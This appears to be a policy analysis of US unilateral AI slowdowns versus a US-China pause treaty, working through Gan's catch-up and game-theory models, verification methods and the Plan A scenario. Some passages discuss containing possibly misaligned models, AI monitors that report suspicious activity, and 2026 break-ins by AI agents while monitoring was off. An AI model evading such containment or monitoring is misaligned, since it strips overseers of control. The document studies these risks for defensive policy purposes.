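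Both figures could mislead. American companies keep some of their strongest models private, so a comparison of released models may understate their lead. Familiar tests may also overstate how well a model trained on another model's answers handles unfamiliar work. On the other hand, Alexander expects China to be best at using AI in factories, robots and weapons. A Chinese army with a slightly older model in thousands of drones might not be behind in any militarily important way.

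The lead can also change quickly. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing direct sales of advanced chips could cut that ratio to about two to one. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. Stealing the weights of the best American model could erase the lead in capability in a day.

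### How long a leader can stop

In the paper on two countries, Gan explains why a six-month lead might allow a pause of more than six months. The follower's own research moves it forward at a speed *a*, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, the follower's speed is therefore *a* + δ*G*, which falls as the gap narrows.

When the leader stops, the gap begins to shrink. As it shrinks there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down, and near the end it has only its own research to rely on. The gap reaches zero after

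*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

months, where ln is the natural logarithm and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops (δ*G*/*a*).

To compare this with the original lead, suppose the follower had been keeping pace. It would then cover the gap in *G*/(*a* + δ*G*) months, which is the lead measured in time. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives

(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

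If *u* is 3.9, this comes to 4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9, or about 2. A lead of six months therefore gives a catch-up time of about 12. The formula implies the following path:

| Months since the leader stopped | Share of the gap remaining | Follower's speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

But the calculation assumes that China would need a year. Gan took the length of the lead and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's estimates, then worked backwards to find what share of the follower's progress would have to come from copying. For a six-month lead, the share is 80%. It would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the real share. A follower that did all its own research at a constant speed would close a six-month lead in six months.

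Twelve months may be too long. The fuller version of the model, where research accelerates, assumes the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of computing power, so if China has a tenth of the American total and uses it equally well, its research would run at about a third of the American pace. In the cases Gan reports that are closest to this, the follower catches up in 7.6 and 9.1 months.

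A leader can also slow down without stopping. It keeps some lead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, which in the example above is a fifth of the leader's original speed. But its safety margin still shrinks. If the leader halved its speed, the gap would settle at 37% of its original size, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to just under seven.

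### Two countries in one calculation

Gan then adds the danger from each country's AI, using the calibration from the paper on labs. The leader's labs act together under a common rule. The follower starts six months behind and races regardless of what the leader does. Its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's would at full speed.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | If the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
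|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 67 | 13 | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research effort moved to safety | 29% | 19 | 10 | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all computing power to customers | 71% | 53 | 18 | 96% |
| 25% of computing power on safety, no limit on speed | 57% | 41 | 16 | 99% |
| 25% on safety, 5% on capability | 41% | 11 | 31 | 86% |
| Research only with older models | 87% | 51 | 36 | 97% |
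| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 49 | 47 | 99% |

(Some of the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

In a race, most of the danger comes from the leading country, since it reaches each dangerous level first. A one-year pause by that country alone cuts the total danger from 80% to 29%, even if the follower continues. But the result depends almost entirely on how the leader uses the year. By the model's formulas, a leader that moves its researchers' computing power to safety learns about safety roughly 2.2 times as fast as usual, and later models carry about 11% of the danger they otherwise would. If the leader stops research and only serves customers, about 60% of that danger remains. The simple pause that the AI Futures Project would start with resembles the second case, although the group sees it as a stopgap.

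The pause also lets the follower catch up after 12 months, and the leader then relies on four times its original computing power to pull ahead again. A government that misjudged Chinese progress by a few months could find that it had already fallen behind.

Requiring more safety research without limiting speed lowers risk by 23 points and doesn't reduce the lead. It does cut customers' share of computing power from 45% to 25%. Still, a government worried about China could impose such a rule without taking any researcher off capability work.

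A foreign rival limits how far a country can slow its own labs. In the model, when labs have no foreign rival, the best common rule puts 0.06% of computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. When a foreign follower is racing, a leader that slow is overtaken after about 13.6 months. The best constant share that keeps the lead is 2.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is then 57%, of which 33 percentage points come from the follower. In this model, a domestic rule deals with much of the commercial race but leaves a large danger that only the other country can remove.

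### When the first arrival changes nothing

The main results assume that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one reaches the end of the takeoff. Gan suggests that the winner might stop the other's programme through a "defensive intervention". If the follower's programme instead runs to the end, the pause achieves very little, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 99% when both race to 94%.

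One remedy available to a single country is to publish its safety research. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the 94% would fall to 62%. If the follower kept its own slower programme but adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the figure would be 47%. Publishing could therefore matter more than the pause itself, provided that Chinese labs used the research and that it didn't also help them build stronger models.

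The other remedy is for the United States to intervene against foreign projects, which may be worse than the problem because fear of intervention could provoke a preventive attack by China. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, describes a strategy called "burn the lead", in which the United States builds a lead of at least a year, uses that time for alignment research and sabotages foreign projects that won't cooperate. Marsh prefers this to an uncontrolled race between companies, but warns that China might escalate once it understood the plan. Assuming that the United States would intervene therefore makes a unilateral pause seem better at preventing loss of control, but also more likely to lead to war.

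### Why a cautious rule can backfire

The monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% when the leader is alone, but raises the total chance from 80% to 97% when a follower is racing.

This happens because the ceiling hardly slows anyone early on, when danger is low. It starts to slow the leader near the end, when models are most capable and most dangerous, so the leader spends a long time just short of the finish. The follower copies the leader's advanced models and catches up, but with less safety knowledge. Both countries then run very dangerous AI for months. The follower never overtakes the leader, so a government that only watched who was ahead might think the rule was working.

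This is a problem for the AI Futures Project, which wants most of the slowdown to come late because smarter AI could then help with safety research. Gan's calibration leaves out that benefit by assuming that a month of safety research yields the same amount of knowledge however capable the models are. If research were much more productive in the late months, the ceiling would look better, though it isn't clear whether this would make up for the danger from the follower. The AI Futures Project would also loosen the ceiling if China sped up, which the simulated rule doesn't do.

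These figures should carry little weight as forecasts. Like the paper on labs, this one is unreviewed and takes its main inputs from the same illustrative judgements. When Gan doubles the length of the takeoff to 36 months, the best pause leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe instead of 29%. More seriously, the follower in the table never reacts. It doesn't slow down out of relief, speed up when it sees an opening or buy more chips. Any of these reactions could affect the results as much as the choice of rule.

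### If other countries only follow

*America First*, an essay from August 2026, makes a more hopeful argument. If Chinese labs keep up by copying American models, slowing American labs would slow everyone, and no treaty would be needed. People who say Chinese labs rely on copying often also say that China will overtake the United States if American labs slow down, but the essay points out that these two claims are hard to reconcile.

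The AI Futures Project makes a milder version of the same point. If American labs slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to train on and less advanced algorithms to steal. American companies would also have more time to improve their security before their models became more capable, so the United States could conceivably end up with a larger lead at the stage when it matters most.

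In the constant-speed formula, a follower that got 99% of its progress from the leader would still close a six-month lead in about 28 months. Only a follower with no research of its own would stay behind forever. The stronger claim, "nearly sufficient", could therefore hold for a couple of years at best, and only if Chinese labs depended on the leader far more than anyone has shown.

The evidence that Chinese labs depend on American ones is weak. *America First* calls the idea speculation and says it rests mostly on "a few interesting tweets", including one researcher's rough estimate for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also acknowledges that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that American labs now use, so they have some ability to advance alone.

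Distillation further complicates the argument because it could continue during an American pause. American companies would still sell access to their existing models, and Chinese labs could keep training on those models' answers until they had nothing more to learn from them. Moonshot has also published Kimi K3's weights, so developers and criminals anywhere could keep using it during the pause.

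A strict rule might also encourage developers to move abroad. Their data centres would be hard to move, and the US government could restrict exports of chips and model weights. Researchers can leave more easily, and another country might welcome them. Developers probably wouldn't move because of a short pause, but they might if the rule looked permanent.

*America First* suggests that labs could preserve their lead by slowing the release of new abilities while continuing to advance internally. That would give Chinese labs less to copy, but it would do little about loss of control, because unreleased models can be dangerous too. It would also widen the gap between what a few companies have and what everyone else can see, which Fist and colleagues list as a danger in itself.

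### What safety rules cost

Much of the political argument concerns rules that are far milder than a pause. To estimate their cost, Alexander assumed that the tests in the California and New York laws would cost a large developer about $25 million, while training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the full cost to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for outside audits and technology that reports where chips are, which campaigners were likely to ask for next.

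On these figures, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as its rival's could still train one about 9.8 times as large. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, the country would lose roughly three to six days of it. The estimate is based on a few conversations and could be badly wrong, but even if the reduction in model size were ten times as large, the lead would shrink by only a month or two.

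Real safeguards can cost more than that. OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20% to computing costs. If every American developer paid that extra 20% on all its computing, the tenfold advantage would fall to about 8.3, which by the same reckoning would shorten the lead by one to two months. That loss is noticeable but much smaller than the damage Alexander expected from selling China advanced chips. He accused people who oppose safety rules because of China, yet support chip sales, of worrying about the wrong thing.

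He also thought some safety rules might help the United States compete. California's law makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights, which could keep out spies, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) likewise argue that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while building the ability to regulate later.

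The low cost of testing and disclosure laws is therefore a good answer to anyone who says they will hand victory to China, but it doesn't answer the same objection to a pause. These laws are cheap partly because they let developers go on as fast as before, whereas a rule strict enough to change the pace would delay them by months. Requiring more safety research falls between the two, since it costs developers a lot of revenue but need not delay them.

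### Facts that would decide it

The most useful thing to know is how much Chinese models would still improve if American models stopped improving. *America First* proposes measuring what share of each foreign model's abilities comes from public American models. Researchers could also track Chinese progress when American labs hold models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If Chinese models kept improving at the usual rate long after American labs stopped releasing new ones, the case for acting alone would be much weaker. One company's decision is a poor test, because Chinese labs can still learn from other American companies' models.

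Washington would also need to know how close China was at any moment, since a pause that uses the whole lead leaves no room for a mistake. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to get better at collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI development. Without good information, officials would probably misjudge when to restart, either doing so too early out of fear or discovering too late that China had overtaken them.

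Beijing's response could matter more than both. The AI Futures Project hopes that China might copy American rules because it wants safe AI too. China might equally see them as an opportunity or a trick, and the latter is roughly how China Daily described Amodei's call for a slower pace. A rule that Washington can tighten if China slows down and relax if it doesn't would be safer than a fixed one, and would give Beijing some reason to slow down.

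Better security would help in almost every case. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion to the follower lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and a leader that used the extra time would face an 18% chance of catastrophe instead of 29%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which represents tighter chip controls, lowers the chance to 24%. Beijing would also have less reason to object to better security than to chip controls, since every country expects its rivals to protect their own technology.

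A slowdown by the United States alone would go badly if Chinese labs could advance on their own, if American developers spent the time selling existing models, or if a rule stalled them just before the most dangerous stage. Even if none of this happened, the AI Futures Project expects a domestic slowdown to give developers about an extra year at most. They could install safeguards they already understand in that time, but they may not be able to invent the ones they lack.

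## What an international agreement adds

Developers would have longer to invent those safeguards if China paused too. A pause by the United States alone has to end once Chinese labs catch up, which takes about 12 months in Gan's main example. If both countries pause, the US lead stays the same, and the pause can last as long as both honor the agreement.

Gan compares pauses of different lengths, all at the start of the takeoff and all with safety research continuing:

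| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |
| Both pause for 48 months | 1.5% |

For the first year, an agreement lowers the risk by only two points more than the leader could alone, because stopping the follower only keeps it from catching up through a stage that is assumed harmless in the model. Stopping the follower would presumably matter more if its AI systems were already dangerous. The big improvement comes from the second year, which a leader acting alone could not take without losing its lead.

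The table assumes that the danger ends for both countries when one completes the takeoff. If the follower also runs its programme to the end, a joint pause of 24 months still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. The two governments would therefore need to agree on how to restart as well as when to stop.

### Whether two rivals would keep their word

Gan uses a small game to work out when two governments would honour a pause. Each country values its own survival at 1 and full control over the technology at 4. Under a pause or in an open race, each expects half of that control, so surviving is worth 3. A country that advances in secret without being detected takes all the control, so surviving is worth 5. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

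| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a higher payoff by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, less than the 2.5 each would get if both paused.

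Monitoring can change that. If inspectors discover a secret programme early enough, the other country restarts its own, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the other country gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting.

A cheater gets 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and 3.2 if they don't. With a 32% chance of being caught, its average payoff is about 2.5, the same as for complying. If the chance is any higher, cheating has a lower average payoff than complying.

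Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the rate per month at which inspectors would uncover a secret programme. If the other country has *w* months in which to respond, the chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−*mw*). The least monitoring that deters cheating is then

*m* = ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*.

At the start of the pause, *w* is the 12 months the follower needs to catch up, so *m* must be at least 0.032. This is fairly weak monitoring, which would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

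For both countries to sign, monitoring must also take away less than they gain from the pause. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, and Gan assumes that each unit of monitoring, *m*, lowers a country's payoff by 27. The most monitoring either will accept is therefore 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. The 0.032 needed to ensure that neither gains by breaking the agreement is below that limit, so the two countries can make an agreement that both prefer to racing.

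Two states that sign an agreement may still race. If each expects the other to cheat, each does best to cheat as well. The game therefore shows only that an agreement could last.

### Why the agreement has a time limit

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A secret programme that starts later has more computing power, so it reaches the leader's frozen level sooner, and the leader has less time to find it and respond. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more:

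| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Least monitoring that deters cheating | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The most inspection that the countries will pay for is enough to deter cheating only while the response time is at least 6.9 months. The response time falls to that level after 18.9 months. More inspection could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for it.

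Halving the price of monitoring would extend the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the price would rule out an agreement from the start. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the limit falls to 10.9 months.

China's progress in chips could make an agreement harder to police. If a follower six months behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and no agreement would be possible at the baseline price. This seems to favour making a deal while the United States has far more chips. But an advantage that makes the leader more likely to win a race also gives the follower less reason to keep to the pause. If the leader expected 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the agreement would fail after 2.9 months.

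There is little reason to trust the dates. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The game also assumes that the leader loses its position if the follower overtakes it during the pause. Yet in the same calibration, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish the takeoff first. For the assumption to hold, a brief lead would have to be useful in itself, for example in a war.

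The risks in the game are also much milder than those in Gan's simulations. When Gan uses the simulated risks in the game, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, racing is so dangerous that a country would rather keep waiting even if it caught its rival cheating, and its rival knows this.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. *AI 2040* has six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (July 2026).

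Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario but speaks only for himself, explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which he considers easy because few companies design them and few factories make them. They would also look for existing chips by checking customer records and searching for huge data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

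The chips would then go to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each country's auditors could inspect the other's machines. Monitoring equipment would show both sides what the chips were doing. Other auditors would work in the factories to make sure that new chips also went to whitesites.

In the scenario, Gan dates the agreement to 2029, but the pause does not start until 2035. In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, up to a capability limit that both governments would raise together. The pause would start when AI has reached the level of top human experts and last until 2040. During it, the existing models would work on alignment inside secured data centres. This depends on people being able to contain models at that level even if some are misaligned. The plan's supporters do not expect this to be possible with superintelligence.

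Plan A limits the delay partly because treaties tend to break down. Astral Codex Ten points to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and to New START, a US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in 2026. Better methods would also make dangerous models cheaper to train, until inspectors could no longer find everyone able to train one.

The other reason is the missing 1.5% of chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme using them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Gan's equations give a broadly similar result. A takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed would last about 15 years for a programme with 1.5% of a leading country's chips, no new chips and nothing to copy, even if it used all its computing power for research. Gan's inputs come largely from the AI Futures Project, so this is not independent confirmation. A programme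 that could copy the permitted models would also go faster.

Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but the two are not directly comparable. Gan's game has a time limit because a cheater can use the chips its country adds during the pause. Under Plan A, those chips would be in places the rival could inspect, so they would be of little use for secret work. But the country would still have them on its own soil if it left the agreement openly. Plan A's pause would also come at a far more advanced stage of AI development than in Gan's example, when the models in use would be much more dangerous.

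Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have already criticised the plan and dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. People who think the danger is small have little reason to want Chinese inspectors in American data centres, and even people who accept the danger can doubt whether the inspections would work.

### What inspectors could check

Much of the technical work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research. MIRI's researchers want an agreement to be possible, so their admissions about what inspectors cannot do are especially informative.

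| Task | Outlook |
|---|---|
| Count the chips in a declared data centre | Possible now, if the host country admits inspectors |
| Follow new chips from the factory | Fairly easy while a few factories make them all |
| Tell whether chips are training a model or only running one | Needs equipment that engineers still have to build; switching the chips off is possible now |
| Find small research projects | No reliable method |
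| Confirm that a country has deleted a dangerous model | May never be possible |

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips leave. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips more than buildings, because many data centres never train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

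It is harder to know what the chips are doing, since most chips that run a model can also train one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach would need special hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, that would check the results without exposing confidential data. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Plan A's equipment is one to two years away.

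Most of the work on verification is still ahead. The Institute for Progress recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and hardware testbeds, and forming a consortium to develop the technology. Amodo writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that research is under way, and compares the task to inventing nuclear verification, which required scientists, engineers and diplomats to work together. Amodo works in the field and would like more teams to join.

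Until the equipment exists, inspectors could check that a rival's chips are disconnected. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls this a last resort because disconnecting the chips would also stop companies from selling access to their existing models. Marsh expects those companies to lobby hard against it.

Rules on research are harder to verify than rules on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and AI systems that read a company's code and report only violations. Some are not ready for use, and Scher knows of no way to find all the small groups of chips on which researchers could try out ideas. However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and large experiments are easier to detect. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people are able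 to advance the best models, which also helps, though it will help less as AI takes over the research.

Several of these methods have precedents. Regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. No country has ever used that power, which suggests that governments may hesitate to use strong inspection rights.

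Verification could also become harder over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a limit on the size of training runs would have to keep falling too. If a company trained a dangerous model before the agreement, its government might be unable to prove that every copy was gone, because software is easy to copy. This is a strong reason to agree before such models exist.

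### Secrets and cheating

Inspections can reveal more than whether a country is complying. A rival's inspector in a data centre might learn how the country trains its models or what its armed forces use them for. Barnett thinks that states may refuse access to military data centres, which would leave the other side unsure what was inside. Gan counts only the money and other resources that monitoring requires. Gan acknowledges this and cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it needs can threaten a country's security.

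That omission could change the result of the game. At the start of the pause, each country is only 0.64 better off under the agreement than in a race, after accounting for monitoring. If a government thought that exposing its secrets would harm it by more than that, it would refuse to sign. After a year, a loss of 0.30 would be enough to deter it. Equipment that could check a narrow fact, such as whether a group of chips had trained a model, would help because inspectors would need to see less.

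Friedman makes a broader objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The plan's supporters call the agreement "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman replies that each side would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. He adds that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but does not give that state a reason to keep accepting the agreement after its leaders or relative power have changed.

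He is right that "trustless" is too strong, though arms control has never required complete trust. His point about changing power is more serious. Gan's time limit is an example, because the agreement fails even though nobody has cheated and the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

Supporters can reasonably reply that inspectors need not catch every cheat, since in the game a one-in-three chance of being caught makes cheating unprofitable on average. But a government that cheated anyway, because it misjudged the odds or cared unusually much about winning, would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries bought all the monitoring they were willing to pay for at the start, it would succeed about half the time. A government that saw a rival's breakthrough as a threat to its existence would probably demand a better chance of catching cheats, which on these figures it could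 not get at an acceptable price.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are far from such an agreement. At the White House in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

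That is the American account. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), reporting on the meetings before the summit, also used the term "AI". The difference may only reflect the name Trump prefers, but it could matter later if American officials wanted to discuss future systems that outthink people and Chinese officials wanted to discuss AI in general.

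The agreement between the US and China on a communication channel for AI incidents has little detail. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the American broadcaster Voice of America, the consultant Paul Triolo says the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.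 He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi would "advance" the dialogue at a regional summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to The Straits Times. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

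Bessent named methods for testing models, human control over the technology, and alerts as topics. None of them limits how fast either country develops AI. They could still make a later limit easier to negotiate, because two governments that test models in similar ways are more likely to agree on which models are dangerous.

### An agreement that ignores developers' practices

A treaty that only limited training would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026. They happened while organisations were testing existing models, and Barnett's plan would let companies keep running today's models. If such a limit had taken effect just after OpenAI trained its research model, the company could have complied and still left its monitoring software off.

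In Gan's model, half of the danger in a full-speed takeoff comes from capable models in use and half from training stronger ones. A pause immediately ends the danger from training, but the danger from existing models continues throughout the pause and falls only as fast as safety research reduces it.

The incident channel would not have helped much in July either. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off, so the US government could have told China only what was already in the news. A government can pass on a warning only after a company has noticed a problem and reported it.

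Plan A covers developers' practices. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with connections so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out. It also describes AI systems from other companies and countries that monitor everything a model does and report anything suspicious to people. These measures would address the weak isolation and missing monitoring behind the 2026 incidents. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness would also let people learn what is dangerous and stop doing it.

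Such terms might also help an agreement last. In one version of Gan's game, the follower has to do as much safety research as the leader as long as both comply. This makes the pause safer without making cheating more rewarding, so each country has more to lose by breaking the agreement. In the example, the time limit rises from 18.9 to 25.5 months. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%, but the same inspectors might be able to do both.

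### Domestic rules come first

In an international agreement, a government can promise only what it can enforce domestically. Under Barnett's plan, each state would apply the limits to its own companies and let other states verify that it had. Speaking to VOA, Triolo makes a similar point about the much smaller matter of incident alerts. Both governments would have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on which reports to share.

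The United States has little of this in place. The White House accord is voluntary, and neither it nor the state laws limit the speed of AI development. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a temporary pause with very little preparation, but would need much more to prove to China that every company was obeying it.

Domestic rules can also partly replace an agreement, but in Gan's game they can make the agreement fail sooner. Suppose safety rules at home cut the chance of catastrophe in a race from 40% to 30% and changed nothing else. A race would then be worth 1.3 to each country instead of 1.0, so both would have less reason to avoid one, and a cheater would have less to fear from detection. The agreement would fail in under six months instead of 18.9. Similarly, Gan finds that the agreement fails within days if a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% chance of catastrophe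 instead of 75%.

Making AI safer at home is still worthwhile, because a country that had removed most of the danger would need a treaty much less. The worry is that domestic rules could reduce the danger only a little and leave both governments content to keep racing.

Rules avoid this problem if they make AI development easier to monitor without making a race any safer. Marsh proposes two. One is a registry of where advanced chips are and who owns them, which he thinks the US government could probably compile for its own territory under existing law. The other is equipment that would restrict a data centre to running approved models. The government would first test it in small American data centres and train a few thousand people to install and check it.

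Marsh would start with a deal in which the two countries show each other their progress and let each other verify their large data centres, without limiting what either can build. He warns that waiting will make this harder, because China is building its own chip industry and each year of racing adds chips that inspectors would later have to find.
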